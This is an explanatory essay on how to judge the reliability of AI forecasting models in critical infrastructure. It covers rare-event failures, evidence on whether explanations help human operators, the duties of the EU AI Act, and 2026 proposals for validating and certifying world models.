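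*A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) objects that assessing reliability at different levels can give different results. Pangu-Weather, for example, predicted typhoon tracks better than physics-based models overall but worse when a storm turned suddenly. A forecaster who trusts whichever model is more reliable must first decide which of those comparisons applies to the current storm. The paper also raises the problem of "update opacity", in which users can't understand a change that developers have made to a model.

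### The rarest events

Being right "most of the time" is too low a standard for a safety system. If one train in 1,000 overruns the junction, a model that always predicts a safe stop is right 99.9% of the time. Durán's answer is to define reliability as a tendency to give correct results across an appropriate range of cases, whether or not they have occurred yet. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024), however, interprets the theory as frequentist, which would tie reliability to how often the algorithm has been right. By Durán's definition, a model could be reliable on icy rails before any train has stopped on ice, but the railway would need evidence other than past stops on ice to believe it.

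Simple models can fail on rare events too. Rudin describes algorithms that search for a short list of rules by minimising

$$\text{share of cases misclassified} + \lambda \times \text{number of rules}.$$

If $\lambda$ is 0.01, each extra rule has to correct at least 1% of all cases to be included. If the rails are icy for only three trains in 1,000, a rule about ice would be left out even if it predicted every overrun. Engineers who think of this problem can avoid it by weighting a missed overrun much more heavily than a false alarm.

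Understanding helps most when it lets engineers reason from conditions they have tested to ones they haven't. Suppose ten trials on icy track show that trains brake at 0.5 metres per second squared. The equation for stopping distance then gives 400 metres from 20 metres per second and 900 metres from 30, even though no train in the trials reached 30. A black-box model might produce the same numbers, but the railway could confirm them only by running more trials on icy track at higher speeds. A saliency map wouldn't help, because it describes the forecast for one input.

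The inference is reliable only if the equation is accurate. If braking on ice weakens at high speed and the equation leaves this out, 900 metres is too short. A readable model can still be wrong, as the planning model that failed in August 1996 was.

An operator can also design the system so that safety doesn't depend on the model's forecasts of rare events. Mussi and colleagues note that railways do this by keeping signalling independent of rescheduling. Railways then mainly need to know how well the model handles delays, which happen often enough to measure.

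### What people do with explanations

Rules that require explanations usually rest on the assumption that explanations help people make better decisions. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and Goldstein (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this assumption in randomised experiments with 3,800 participants, who estimated apartment prices with the help of a model. The models gave identical predictions but differed in how many inputs they displayed and in whether participants could see how they worked or saw only a black box.

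Participants who saw a clear model with few inputs were better at predicting its output, but no better at following its advice when that would have helped them. When the model made a large mistake, participants who could see its workings were worse at noticing and correcting it, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

Trained grid operators might do better than people pricing apartments. The result also doesn't contradict Rudin's experience in New York, where analysts used readable models to repair the data over many rounds. A display that could distract an operator who has five minutes could still help an analyst.

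There is little evidence from control rooms. Mussi and colleagues based their paper partly on a workshop with companies that run power, rail and air-traffic networks, including the French grid operator RTE, Deutsche Bahn and NAV Portugal. They argue that systems built only from black boxes often fail to meet such operators' needs, but acknowledge that evidence on how transparency affects response time, workload and situational awareness is limited.

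Their recommendations are therefore mostly about design. They distinguish explanation, which covers why a system did something, from transparency, which shows what it is doing now. An operator might see a goal such as "reduce the load in Region A by 20%", followed by the generators and switches that would achieve it, with further detail only on request. The operator should also be able to try alternatives, because an operator given only a ready-made explanation still has to take it on trust.

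Mussi and colleagues also warn against making people supervisors only, and suggest having operators direct the AI systems and assign them tasks. Vigilance drops quickly when people only watch, and skills fade without use. An operator who has stopped paying attention won't catch a bad forecast, even if it comes with a good explanation.

### What European law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions about individuals that rest solely on automated processing. Rudin objects that where the regulation calls for an explanation, it doesn't make clear whether the explanation must be accurate or complete. Because these rules concern decisions about individuals, they have little bearing on infrastructure forecasts such as the pressure in a gas pipe.

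Annex III of the EU AI Act, which lists high-risk uses, includes AI systems intended as safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure and road traffic, or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Mussi and colleagues describe energy and mobility as high-risk sectors under the Act, but this entry covers only safety components and leaves out railways and air traffic. It would probably cover a model that closes a gas valve when it predicts dangerous pressure, but not one that helps to plan power lines ten years ahead.

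Four articles contain the duties that matter most here:

- Article 9 requires a risk management process throughout the system's life, including tests against measures and thresholds set in advance.
- Article 13 requires enough transparency for the deployer, such as a utility, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions have to state the system's accuracy and known limits.
- Article 14 requires oversight by people who understand those limits, know the danger of relying too much on the system, and can override or stop it.
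- Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

None of them requires anyone to interpret a model's weights. A supplier could argue that tested error margins, clear warnings and good instructions are enough for a utility to interpret a black-box forecast. An authority might reply that operators still can't recognise a bad forecast.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people significantly affected by certain decisions the right to an explanation of the role a high-risk AI system played, but it expressly excludes the systems the Act lists under critical infrastructure. If a utility disconnects a neighbourhood because a model predicts an overload, the residents can't use Article 86 to find out why.

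The EU's 2026 Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety legislation already regulates.

### Proposals for world models

Three American proposals from 2026 deal specifically with world models, and none makes explanation a condition of use. Zhang and colleagues want safeguards to become stricter as a system gets closer to safety-critical simulation or physical action. They tie the safeguards to the deployment rather than the type of model because a single network can now generate images, simulate and plan, so developers could easily get around limits written for each type. A public agency that relies on a vendor's simulator would have the right to examine it and would also need real-world tests.

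Zhang and colleagues call human oversight imperative where the stakes are highest, because world models are only partly interpretable. The evidence on human performance makes this the weakest part of their plan. An overseer needs an independent way to tell a good forecast from a bad one, such as a second sensor or a conventional simulation. Their institute has received funding from Nvidia and Google, which both develop world models, but says it does not let funders determine its research.

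Stanford Law School puts the duty to validate a model on whoever deploys the system. The duty begins when the model's output moves physical equipment, informs a safety decision or supports a certification that others rely on. So a utility could try out a learned power-flow model freely, but would have to validate it before using it to approve connections that might overload a line. The deployer would also have to make sure the system behaves safely in conditions the model left out or got wrong.

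In a paper for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, Tran asks policymakers who has the authority to certify a system that uses a world model before it enters critical infrastructure. Existing agencies each cover part of the field, and she finds gaps between them. For example, the US Defense Department's manual for testing autonomous systems does not address whether the simulated world in which a system was trained is trustworthy.

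She also asks what regulators should do about faults that appear only after deployment. A JEPA model produces no picture to inspect, so the first sign of an error may be what the robot or valve does. If testing beforehand is less informative, regulation may have to rely more on monitoring after deployment, recalls, liability, and runtime monitors that can intervene. But researchers can probe such a model or attach a decoder, so inspection is more feasible than Tran suggests. Liability also has limits as a safeguard against rare disasters, because a supplier with €10 million in assets can't pay for a blackout that costs €1 billion and so has too little financial reason to prevent one.

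Zhang and colleagues and Stanford Law School both consider rigid rules premature, because the designs are changing and the science of evaluating them is incomplete. For example, the best reported Physics-IQ score roughly doubled between 2025 and 2026, from under 30 to almost 60. A pass mark of 40 would have excluded every model at first and admitted some a year later, but it would not have shown whether any of them could predict where a train stops.

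In reply, Stanford Law School proposes fixing the questions a deployer must answer and letting the required evidence develop with the technology. The deployer would have to state what the model must represent for its intended use, what real-world evidence shows that it does, where it stops being reliable and what happens then. A deployer who can't answer "has substituted an assumption for evidence". Grid regulation already works somewhat like this, because a planner can make the regular comparisons with the real grid that NERC requires whether the model is a set of equations, a closed inverter model or a neural network.

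When questions have no pass marks, the outcome depends heavily on who judges the answers. Stanford Law School's list therefore also includes questions about whether anyone tested the model independently, who approved the evidence and who can stop the deployment. A utility could answer every question and still be relying on the vendor's word if the vendor did the testing and the utility has no engineers who can challenge it.
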